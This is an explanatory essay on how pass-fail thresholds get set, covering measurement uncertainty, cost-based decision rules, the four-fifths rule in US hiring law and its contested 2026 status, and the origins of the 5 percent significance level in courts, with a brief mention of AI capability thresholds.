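# How pass-fail thresholds get chosen, from disparate impact rules to dangerous capability triggers

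## What a threshold is and what could justify one

A threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which the outcome of a rule changes. Regulators, courts, professional bodies and companies use thresholds to turn measurements into yes-or-no decisions. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US agencies generally treat a hiring procedure as suspect when one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The Code of Virginia requires face recognition software to have shown at least 98 percent true positives in a federal test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, used a figure of 5× when it tested how much Claude Opus 4 helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon.

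Each of these numbers could have been different; the 80 percent rule, for example, could have been a 75 or 90 percent rule. The reason people gave for a number matters, and so does whether that reason leads to it. A number has a derivation if it follows from stated harms, costs or risks by reasoning that another person could repeat. It is a convention if people keep it because they have agreed on it or are used to it.

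### Four choices in every pass-fail rule

Anyone who writes a pass-fail rule has to choose a metric (the quantity to compare), a cut-off, a way of handling uncertain measurements, and a consequence. A speeding example in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal metrology, has all four. The metric is a car's speed, and the cut-off is 100 km/h. The police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent, so a car measured at 101 km/h may well have been travelling at 99. Police who want to be at least 99.9 percent sure that the driver broke the limit should issue a ticket only when the reading is at least 107 km/h, 7 km/h above the limit. The consequence is the ticket and possibly a court appearance.

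The guide describes three ways to handle the uncertainty. Under simple acceptance, the inspector only compares the reading with the limit; for a reading right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50 percent. Guarded acceptance puts the pass mark inside the limit, so that few bad items pass. Guarded rejection puts it outside, as with the speeding ticket, so that an item that fails has almost certainly broken the limit. Either margin reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The guide supplies the arithmetic but leaves the limits to its users, as "business or policy decisions".

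AI developers face the same choice with much vaguer measurements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. This is a form of guarded acceptance, because the company treated the model as having crossed the threshold while it was still unsure.

How carefully a threshold must be set depends on what happens when it is crossed. Some thresholds are only triggers. Crossing them starts further duties or scrutiny but does not settle the matter, so a rough number does less harm. Another of OIML's examples concerns nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to promote growth but that some animals produce naturally. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, the laboratory adds a margin of 0.37, and a sample at 2.37 or above goes on to a confirmation procedure. The laboratory needs to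 be only 95 percent sure, compared with 99.9 percent for the speeding ticket. It makes sense to demand less certainty when a second test will follow, although the guide derives neither percentage. The 80 percent figure in hiring is also a trigger, because a ratio below it counts as evidence but does not decide the case. Virginia's 98 percent is closer to a final decision, because software that has not reached it fails a condition of use.

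### Two errors and what they cost

A false positive flags a case that should pass, and a false negative, or miss, passes a case that should be flagged. (Quality inspectors often reverse the terms, as in OIML's guide, where a "false positive" is a bad item that got through.) Both errors occur because true cases and non-cases can produce the same evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its drawing, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so any cut-off between 10 and 40 misclassifies some people.

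Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In an example from the same authors, doctors who follow up every woman whose probability of breast cancer is above 5 percent find 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 percent, they find 95 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 50 of 100 healthy women. The test is as accurate as before, so which threshold is better depends on how bad each error is.

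Suppose that a false alarm costs C, a miss costs L, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability of harm in the case at hand. If the decision-maker acts, the action is wasted with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the decision-maker does nothing, the expected cost is pL. Acting is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + L).

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer built a model of this kind to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating, as *The threshold model revisited* recounts. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the same derivation for medical prediction models, and Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives it for machine learning. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the unit can be money, lives or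 anything else. With C = 1 and L = 19 the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. Other values of L move it a long way:

| Cost of a miss (a false alarm costs 1) | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad each error is taken to be. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent and refuse it otherwise. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Even a threshold of 50 percent, which may look neutral, implies that the two errors are equally bad. Elkan points out that this assumption is built into standard learning algorithms and can be wrong. For example, a bank may do well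 to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The breast cancer figures illustrate the rule. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 percent finds 15 more cancers but gives 570 more healthy women a false alarm, or 38 for each extra cancer found. Lowering it is worthwhile if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, but if a miss is only 19 times as bad, the threshold should stay at 5 percent.

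The rule yields a number once somebody supplies the ratio, but choosing the ratio is hard. Rousson and Zumbrunn call it "typically subjective" and expect it to differ from one doctor or patient to the next. A patient can at least use their own ratio, but a legislature has to pick one for everybody, often when false alarms harm one group of people and misses harm another.

When the metric is a score or a pressure reading rather than a probability, the decision-maker also needs the base rate, the share of true cases in the population. Swets and colleagues give a formula from signal detection theory, the study of telling signals from noise. In the notation used here, with base rate b, a reading justifies action when true cases produce it at least (1 − b)/b × C/L times as often as non-cases do. If L is still 19 times C and 1 person in 100 has the disease, the reading must be about 5.2 times as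 common among the sick as among the healthy. If 1 in 10 has it, 0.47 times is enough. The right cut-off for eye pressure is therefore higher in general screening, where the disease is rarer, than in a specialist clinic, even if everyone agrees on C and L. A single fixed score can match the rule in only some settings. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) likewise argue that in science generally, values bear on how much evidence is enough but can't determine the threshold without base rates.

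### Chance and uncertain measurements

Three statistical ideas come up whenever a rule relies on a sample. The standard deviation measures how widely values scatter around their average. It is calculated by squaring each value's distance from the average, averaging those squares and taking the square root. In the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 68 percent of values lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two. If many people each toss a fair coin 100 times, their counts of heads will average 50, with a standard deviation of 5.

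A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as extreme. The usual cutoff is 5 percent. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by 11 or more about 3.5 percent of the time, so 61 heads is significant. It differs by 10 or more about 5.7 percent of the time, so 60 heads is not. Statisticians call this percentage the p-value. It is easy to confuse with the p in the cost rule, especially when both are compared with 5 percent. The cost rule uses the probability of harm given the evidence, whereas a p-value is the probability of evidence at least this extreme if there is nothing to find. Converting one to the other requires a base rate, so the 19-to-1 ratio in the table does not justify a 5 percent significance level.

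Significance also depends on the amount of data. Getting 51 percent heads in 10,000 coin tosses is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but getting 59 percent heads in 100 tosses is not.

A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured result. Statisticians build 95 percent intervals by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 uses. Suppose a system gets 98 cases right out of 100. The 95 percent interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 93 to 99.8 percent, so a requirement of "at least 98 percent" could mean several things. If the requirement applies to the estimate, the system passes. If it applies to the lower end of the interval, the system fails, as would any system on a 100-case test, because even a perfect score gives a lower end of about 96.4 percent. Passing would take at least 183 cases, all correct.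 If the rule rejects only systems whose whole interval lies below 98 percent, 95 right out of 100 is enough, because that interval reaches 98.4 percent. How a rule handles uncertainty can change the effective pass mark more than most arguments about the cut-off would.

### Five places a number can come from

The cost rule is the model for deriving a threshold from harms and costs, and a threshold derived this way should change when they do. Swets and colleagues noted that a less invasive needle biopsy had made false alarms in breast cancer diagnosis less serious, and thought doctors might have adopted a more lenient threshold as a result. If the costs change greatly and nobody considers revisiting the threshold, it probably wasn't derived from them.

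One alternative is to set the threshold by comparison with existing practice or human performance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers of the most advanced AI models rely on "marginal risk", the added risk relative to some baseline, and that their baselines differ. With a comparison, nobody has to decide how bad it would be to pass something that should have failed. But any flaw in the baseline carries over to the threshold, and two developers with different baselines can reach opposite answers about the same model.

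Many thresholds, such as 5 percent, 95 percent and two standard deviations, also come from statistical habit. In OIML's guide, a common margin for guarded acceptance is twice the standard uncertainty, which limits the chance of passing a bad item to at most 2.3 percent. That figure follows from the margin and doesn't reflect any estimate of the loss a bad item would cause.

Rule-makers may also base a threshold on what current products can pass. This is often sensible, since a threshold that no product can meet amounts to a ban. But the resulting number only reflects what products on the market could achieve when the rule was written, so it doesn't show how much error people can tolerate.

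A threshold can also be a negotiated compromise. A party that considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm wants to act at 20 percent, one that considers it 99 times as bad wants to act at 1 percent, and they may agree on 5 or 10. Bargaining can be justified when misses and false alarms harm different people, because the cost rule does not settle whose losses count for more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* collects proposals, some of which would involve the public in decisions about acceptable AI risk, for instance through panels of interested groups.

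Real thresholds often have more than one of these origins, and an official explanation written afterwards can make a compromise look like a calculation. A fair check is to give someone the stated reasons without the number and see whether they arrive at it.

### The case for a fixed line

A convention can be worth keeping even if it fails that check. People can plan around a known number. An employer can calculate its selection rates before an agency does, and a manufacturer can design a product to meet a threshold that every buyer uses. A fixed number is also hard for interested parties to influence. If officials weighed the consequences afresh in each case, the party with the most at stake would have a strong reason to dispute the weights given to them, and would often know the most about the case.

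The classic legal defence of line-drawing is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). The case concerned a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages, which applied to loans of five years or more and exempted shorter ones. The US Supreme Court's majority struck the distinction down as arbitrary, since a taxed loan might differ from an untaxed one only in running for 60 months instead of 59. Holmes, with three other justices, replied that the law must distinguish night from day and childhood from maturity, and that somewhere "a point has to be fixed or a line has to be drawn". Any such point looks arbitrary by itself and could be moved slightly either way. Holmes thought courts should accept the legislature's choice when no mathematical or logical method can fix the point precisely, unless that choice is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

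Justice Louis Brandeis added a long list of equally sharp lines that the Court had let stand. One law required a washroom at a mine if 20 employees asked for it, but not if 19 did. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir left $10,000 kept $9,700, while an heir left $10,001 kept $9,600.96. The second example shows that a line can be harsh because of its consequence rather than its cut-off. Illinois applied the higher rate to the whole legacy. If it had taxed only the part above $10,000 at that rate, the extra dollar would have cost the heir a few cents with the same cut-off.

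Holmes's argument justifies having a line and some tolerance about where it goes, but it does not show that any particular number is right. It is weaker where there is a method for choosing the number, which the cost rule provides at least partly. People who cannot agree on exactly how bad a miss is may still agree that it is between 9 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold between 2 and 10 percent. Within that range a legislature might as well choose a round number and keep to it, but a threshold of 30 percent would need a different argument.

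## The four-fifths rule in hiring

The four-fifths rule, also called the 80 percent rule, is the kind of line Holmes defended, except that no legislature drew it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, contains no percentage. The number comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to help them decide which employers to look at more closely. Software developers later built the rule into hiring tools, and in 2026 the federal government moved to withdraw the guidelines.

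### From *Griggs* to the Uniform Guidelines

In the 1960s many American employers chose staff by written test. The tests often kept out minority applicants, and in many cases nobody had shown that people with higher scores did the job better. Title VII allowed "professionally developed" ability tests that were not designed, intended or used to discriminate, and some employers concluded that any professionally developed test was lawful if they did not mean to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which Congress had created to help administer Title VII, disagreed. It considered a test that screened out a higher proportion of minority applicants lawful only if the test measured or predicted job performance, whatever the employer's intent.

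In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", even when the employer does not intend to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements put black applicants and employees at a disadvantage, and neither was significantly related to success in the job. Lawyers call a substantially lower selection rate for one group disparate impact or adverse impact.

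The justices did not say how much lower the rate had to be. In California, a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing worked on state hiring guidelines in 1971 and 1972 and settled on 80 percent. The federal agencies took longer to agree, and by the end of 1976 they had two conflicting sets of guidelines. In August 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice replaced both with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule.

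In the preamble to the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, the agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" and a "practical device" for keeping their attention on serious discrepancies in hiring and promotion, not a legal definition of discrimination. More than 200 organisations and individuals had commented on a draft. Some employers and professionals wanted a test of statistical significance instead of the rule, while some civil rights groups thought an employer could discriminate unlawfully and still stay above 80 percent.

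The agencies rejected both complaints. They replied that most employers do not hire or promote enough people in most jobs to make statistical significance the main test. They added that people make many everyday decisions on information that would not pass such a test, and that courts had found adverse impact without a significance test, including in *Griggs*.

These are reasons for having a rough rule and basing it on a ratio, but none of them explains why the threshold is 80 percent rather than 75 or 85. The agencies gave no estimate of the harm either kind of error would do, so according to the official explanation, 80 percent is a convention.

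### The formula and its exceptions

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected from it divided by the number who applied. The rule compares two such rates:

ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

Under the regulation in the EEOC's *Information on impact*, the agencies will generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above 0.80. The wording does not cover a ratio of exactly 0.80. Employers make the comparison by sex and by race or ethnic group. They can do it once a year and can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the relevant labour force.

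A ratio above 0.80 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. People who expect rejection may never apply, and the ratio covers only those who do. A ratio below 0.80 may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of minority or female applicants. For example, an employer that advertises widely among women may attract many who are not qualified and therefore reject a larger share of women.

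When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at results over a longer period, or at results from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer members of a group than expected from the labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The agencies first apply the rule to the whole selection process, which they call the "bottom line". If an employer's written test excludes many black applicants but the employer makes up for it at a later stage, so that the overall ratio is above 0.80, the agencies will usually leave the test alone. They prefer to spend their resources on employers whose overall hiring excludes people. They make exceptions for practices such as height requirements that courts have already found unrelated to a similar job. The bottom line limits only government enforcement,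 so an applicant whom the test excluded can still file a complaint and go to court.

### What happens below 80 percent

An employer whose ratio is below 0.80 must either change the procedure to eliminate the adverse impact or justify the procedure. Justifying it normally means validating it, which is showing with evidence that it is related to the job. The Guidelines recognise three kinds of evidence. The employer can show that people with higher scores later perform better at work, that the test is a sample of the work itself (like a typing test for a typist), or that the test measures a trait the job requires, such as leadership ability. While validating a procedure, the employer should look for alternatives that would serve the same purpose about as well with less adverse impact.

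Court cases follow a similar sequence, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991 without giving a ratio for any step. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by pointing to an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

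Validation is expensive, so the trigger has more force than the phrase "rule of thumb" suggests. The Justice Department has counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for the first kind of evidence, 19 for the second and 25 for the third. An employer can avoid all of this by keeping its ratio above 0.80, whether or not its test is valid. Psychologists thought the 1977 draft encouraged invalid tests as long as the tests had no adverse impact. The agencies replied that a procedure "should be as job related as possible", but they still let employers choose between validating it and removing the impact.

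### Four worked examples

The ratio does not account for how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* illustrates this with two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with 10. Each firm hires 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, so both have a ratio of 0.67.

At the larger firm the overall hiring rate is 25 percent. If men and women had the same prospects, the standard deviation of the gap between their rates would be

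√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.061.

The observed gap is 0.10, or about 1.6 standard deviations, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. The table adds two examples with ratios above 0.80.

| Selected from each group | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 men, 20 of 100 women | 0.67 | 1.6 | Flagged |
| 3 of 10 men, 2 of 10 women | 0.67 | 0.5 | Flagged |
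| 600 of 1,000 men, 520 of 1,000 women | 0.87 | 3.6 | Not flagged |
| 98 of 100 men, 90 of 100 women | 0.92 | 2.4 | Not flagged |

If the firm with 10 applicants of each sex had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group.

In the third example, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 10,000, yet the employer is above the four-fifths threshold and would still be above it if it had hired 39 fewer women. The exception for differences that are significant in both statistical and practical terms could bring this employer back under scrutiny. But somebody would have to argue that 8 percentage points matter in practice, and the Guidelines give no figure for practical significance.

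The fourth example has a different problem. Its result depends on the choice of metric, which comes before the choice of cut-off. The pass rates of 98 percent for men and 90 percent for women are close, but 2 percent of the men fail and 10 percent of the women do, a fivefold difference. If the agencies had compared rejection rates instead of selection rates, the same results would have looked like a severe disparity.

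How large a difference the rule tolerates therefore depends on how selective the employer is:

| Highest group's selection rate | Lowest rate for another group at a ratio of 0.80 | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.4 | 1.004 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 72% | 18 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 78.4% | 19.6 | 10.8 |

Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 percent. The rule flags the first, where the ratio of the black hiring rate to the white rate is 0.75, and clears the second, where it is 0.81. Per 1,000 black applicants, the first employer hires 5 fewer than it would at the white rate, and the second hires 170 fewer. Raghavan and Kim point out that it is far from obvious that the first is the greater threat to equal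 opportunity. A defender of the ratio could answer that a 25 percent lower chance of being hired is a serious loss when jobs are scarce, but the preamble doesn't make that argument.

The same test can also meet or miss the four-fifths threshold depending on the pass mark. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, about 31 percent of the other group will pass, for a ratio of 0.62. If the employer lowers the pass mark until 93 percent of the higher-scoring group passes, 84 percent of the other group will pass, and the ratio rises to 0.90. An employer can therefore comply by setting an easy pass mark and then ranking everyone who passes, although the ranking itself may need justifying if it produces adverse impact.

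### False alarms and misses

The four-fifths rule can flag an employer by chance alone. Suppose an employer selects 25 percent of applicants with no regard to sex. If 10 men and 10 women apply, the selection rate for one sex will be below four-fifths of the other's about 78 percent of the time. With 100 of each, this happens about 36 percent of the time, and with 1,000 of each, less than 1 percent. The rule also misses real disparities. If an employer's practices give men a 30 percent chance of selection and women a 21 percent chance, the true ratio is 0.70. With 100 applicants of each sex, the observed ratio will still be 0.80 or higher more than a quarter of the time.

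These figures weaken the agencies' 1978 defence of the ratio. The agencies preferred it to a significance test because most employers are small, but at small employers the ratio mostly reflects chance. They were in effect choosing between many false positives from the ratio and many false negatives from a significance test. For example, if an employer hired 4 of 10 men and none of 10 women, the difference would fall just short of significance at the 5 percent level on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

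The four-fifths ratio can be a better trigger than a significance test. A false positive may lead only to a question about longer-term data, and the Guidelines have an exception for such cases. Raghavan and Kim also note that significance tests become too sensitive at very large employers, where even small differences that may not warrant legal action are statistically significant. A rule that uses both tests can cover some of the weaknesses of each, and the Guidelines come close to this through their exceptions. But an employer that checks only its ratio will miss those exceptions, which correct the ratio's errors.

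### How courts have treated the rule

Scholars and advocates on all sides attacked the four-fifths rule soon after the agencies adopted it, mostly for its likely effects as a test for discrimination. Courts have largely declined to use it as one. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court noted the technical criticism and said the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court called it "a helpful benchmark in certain circumstances" that courts should not treat as generally decisive. Police officers in that case had challenged a drug test that nearly everyone passed, so, as in the fourth example above, pass rates were close but failure rates were far apart.

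Raghavan and Kim conclude from court decisions that a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Some courts have required employers to justify a practice on the basis of a low ratio alone, while others have refused, particularly when the samples were small. Ratios above 0.80 have not automatically protected employers. Judges more often ask whether a difference is statistically significant, commonly using a threshold of two or three standard deviations, and some also ask whether it is large enough to matter.

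This history supports the agencies' main defence, that they wrote the rule as an enforcement screen, not a definition of discrimination. A ratio that any personnel office can calculate is a reasonable way for an agency with limited staff to sort thousands of employers. Most of the technical objections matter less for a screen, because a flagged employer can bring better evidence. The defence is weaker for employers that are not flagged. Nobody asks them for better evidence unless an applicant sues, so a ratio above 0.80 often settles the matter.

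### A target for software developers

Many employers now use algorithms to screen applications. Such a program typically learns from data on past applicants or employees and predicts, for example, how likely a new applicant is to stay for two years. Developers who wanted to show that their programs were fair borrowed the four-fifths rule from the law. Researchers adopted it as one measure of fairness, both in hiring and in other uses. Vendors cited it as evidence of legal compliance, and some auditors used it as their test.

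The agencies used the ratio to examine decisions employers had already made, whereas developers use it while building the program. In the academic version, a learning algorithm searches for the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.80. Commercial developers usually work more manually. They build a model, compare selection rates, remove the data that contribute most to any large difference, and repeat these steps until the model passes.

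Raghavan and Kim object first that a ratio above 0.80 does not protect an employer in court. Their deeper objection is to developers optimising for the ratio, which depends only on whom the model selects and which groups they belong to, not on whether the selections are any good. A model that picks applicants at random is useless to the employer, but it will tend to select all groups at equal rates and pass. A developer can also raise the ratio without finding out why the model favoured one group.

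The result also depends heavily on the test data. Suppose a model selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women in a test file, for a ratio of 0.70. If the developer adds 40 well-qualified women and the model selects them all, the women's rate rises to 250 of 1,040 and the ratio to just over 0.80. Neither the model nor the prospects of women who apply for real jobs have changed. Even an honest developer can't certify a model once and for all, because applicants in Atlanta may differ from those in New York, and the same model may pass in one city and fail in the other. When a recruiter asks a platform for the ten best matches among its stored profiles, it is also unclear who counts as an applicant.

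Raghavan and Kim still want developers to consider selection rates. Measures of accuracy depend on records of who did well, and a prejudiced manager's performance reviews would corrupt those records. Selection rates don't rely on the reviews, so they can reveal a difference that an accuracy measure would hide. Models that are about equally accurate may also differ widely in adverse impact, which gives developers a good reason to look for the one with the least. Raghavan and Kim would combine comparisons of selection rates with tests that are possible only before a model is in use. These include checking whether a given score means the same thing for different groups and whether the predictions are less accurate for one group than for the rest.

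### The 2026 dispute over disparate impact

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, challenged the legal basis of the four-fifths rule. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions were unconstitutional as the EEOC applied them. Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, had requested the opinion.

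The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than others, so employers that fear liability will adjust their decisions by race to even out the results. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Office says the case shows how a rule about unequal results can push employers to treat people unequally, which the Constitution forbids the government to require or encourage. It concludes that unequal results can lead to liability only when they indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

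This reading would change what each side has to prove. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. A person suing would have to prove that the particular practice caused the difference and identify an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Office called the validation requirements in the Uniform Guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional.

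The Office objects to the duty that follows when an employer's ratio falls below 80 percent, not to the level of the cut-off or the choice of statistic. The same reasoning would apply to a 70 percent rule or a significance test. If almost any rational explanation were enough to justify a hiring test, an employer with a ratio of 0.60 would be little worse off than one with a ratio of 0.90.

A fixed ratio is easy to turn into a hiring target. An employer that has hired 30 percent of its male applicants can see that it needs to hire at least 24 percent of its female applicants to meet the rule, and it can adjust its decisions accordingly. A vaguer standard would give a less precise target, but employers would still have an incentive to adjust their numbers. The agencies answered in 1978 that an employer could always keep its procedure by showing that it was job-related. The Office replies that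 validation had become so burdensome that adjusting the numbers was easier.

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarises in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The former officials argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its original text also forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of employment opportunities. They say the Supreme Court has long enforced the rules on disparate impact alongside the ban on intentional discrimination. They add that the Office relied on a separate opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and gave no evidence that the established reading pressures employers to hire by race.

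They also object to presuming that selection procedures are job-related, because employers could then use a wide range of criteria without showing that the criteria matter for the job. They are particularly concerned about automated hiring systems, and they call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" for them. The former officials have the stronger argument on the statute. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to make employers liable for practices that cause a disparate impact and to put the burden of justification on them, and it is hard to find a requirement that amounts to likely intent in that text. The constitutional question is more open. The Supreme Court expressly left it undecided in *Ricci*, and in a 2015 housing case it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity could raise serious constitutional questions.

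As Husch Blackwell points out, the opinion cannot amend Title VII or bind federal courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But federal agencies have begun to abandon the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, the successor to the Civil Service Commission, has removed them from the rules for federal hiring. The EEOC has put rescinding them on its regulatory agenda, which, as the law firm Ogletree notes, states the agency's intentions but does not change the law. According to another law firm, Seyfarth, Lucas cited the June opinion in July in a debate over collecting demographic data from employers, and indicated that a future proposal would address the issues the opinion raised.

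By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rescission had been reported by early December. If the rescission takes effect, the EEOC will no longer have an official ratio for deciding which employers to examine. Courts would still have to decide how large a difference counts as a disparate impact, because the statute has never included a number.

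## The 5 percent significance level in courts and drug trials

Statisticians adopted the 5 percent significance level in the 1920s as a convenient standard for research. Judges now often prefer it to the four-fifths ratio, and drug regulators apply it to clinical trials, but neither courts nor regulators derived it from the harm their own errors would cause.

### Fisher's convenient limit

In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), Ronald Fisher, a British statistician at an agricultural research station, noted that a normally distributed result lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average 1 time in 20. He found it "convenient to take this point as a limit" for judging significance, and rounded it to two standard deviations. In a 1926 paper on field experiments, he added that anyone who thought 1 in 20 too lax could use 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. He preferred 5 percent and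 ignored results that did not reach that level.

Fisher did not estimate the harm from a false lead or a missed discovery. He also expected researchers to repeat their experiments. In the 1926 paper he accepted a fact as established only if a well-designed experiment rarely failed to reach the 5 percent level, so a single significant result was a reason to continue experimenting.

Fisher's 5 percent figure came partly from earlier practice, as Cowles and Davis argued in *On the Origins of the .05 Level of Statistical Significance* (1982). Nineteenth-century scientists measured scatter with the "probable error", the distance from the average within which half of all results fall. In a normal distribution this is 0.6745 standard deviations. Many researchers took a result seriously if it was at least three probable errors from the average, which is 2.02 standard deviations. Chance alone produces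 a gap that large about 4.3 percent of the time. Fisher's threshold was close to this older one, expressed in the newer unit of standard deviations and rounded to 5 percent.

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built a theory of testing around two errors, which statisticians now call Type I (a false positive) and Type II (a false negative). They left investigators to decide how to balance the two, and most kept the 5 percent significance level.

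### Two or three standard deviations

American courts were slow to use probability calculations. In *Whitus v. Georgia* (1967), a jury discrimination case, the Supreme Court calculated a probability in a footnote but called it "unnecessary to our disposition", as *Statistical Evidence in Jury Discrimination Cases* recounts. Ten years later, the Court made serious use of such a calculation.

*Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) concerned grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. The U.S. Supreme Court described a "key man" system in which a judge appointed three to five commissioners, who then picked 15 to 20 people for the list. About 79.1 percent of the county's population was Mexican American. Over 11 years the county summoned 870 people, so random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans. The actual number was 339. The standard deviation of the expected number is

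√(870 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 12,

so the shortfall of 349 was about 29 standard deviations. In footnote 17 the Court offered a general rule for large samples: a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make random selection "suspect to a social scientist".

The Court did not explain why a social scientist would draw the line there, or why a court should draw it in the same place. It did not need to, because a gap of 29 standard deviations would fail any test anyone has proposed. The phrase also leaves a wide choice, since chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 1 time in 22, but a gap of more than three only about 1 time in 370.

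Three months later the Court repeated the phrase in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about hiring teachers in a suburb of St. Louis. The district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them black. If the labour market included the city of St. Louis, where many black teachers worked, 15.4 percent of available teachers were black and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 percent and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The choice of labour market therefore mattered far more than the choice between two and three standard deviations. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to decide which comparison was right, and added that they did not mean to require precise calculations of significance.

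Courts with closer cases had to take the phrase more literally. In *Boykins v. Maggio* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the *Castaneda* arithmetic to a pool of 670 potential jurors. It expected 93 black members and found 79, a gap of 1.56 standard deviations. Among the 192 people who actually served, it expected 27 and found 17, a gap of two standard deviations. The first gap is below the threshold partly because of the pool's size. With four times as many people and the same proportion of black members, the gap would have doubled to 3.12 standard deviations, even if officials had treated people no differently.

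As Raghavan and Kim noted, this makes the test too sensitive at very large employers. Suppose an employer selects about half of its applicants, with equal numbers of men and women applying:

| Applicants of each sex | Smallest gap in selection rates that is significant at 5 percent |
|---|---|
| 50 | 19.6 percentage points |
| 500 | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points |
| 50,000 | 0.6 points |

An employer with 50,000 applicants of each sex would fail the significance test if it selected 50 percent of the men and 49.3 percent of the women. This sensitivity was less of a problem in *Castaneda*, where the issue was whether commissioners had deliberately left people out, and ruling out chance was a natural first step. In a disparate impact case, the employer's intent is irrelevant. Few hiring tests affect two groups exactly the same way, so with enough applicants almost any of them will produce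 a significant difference.

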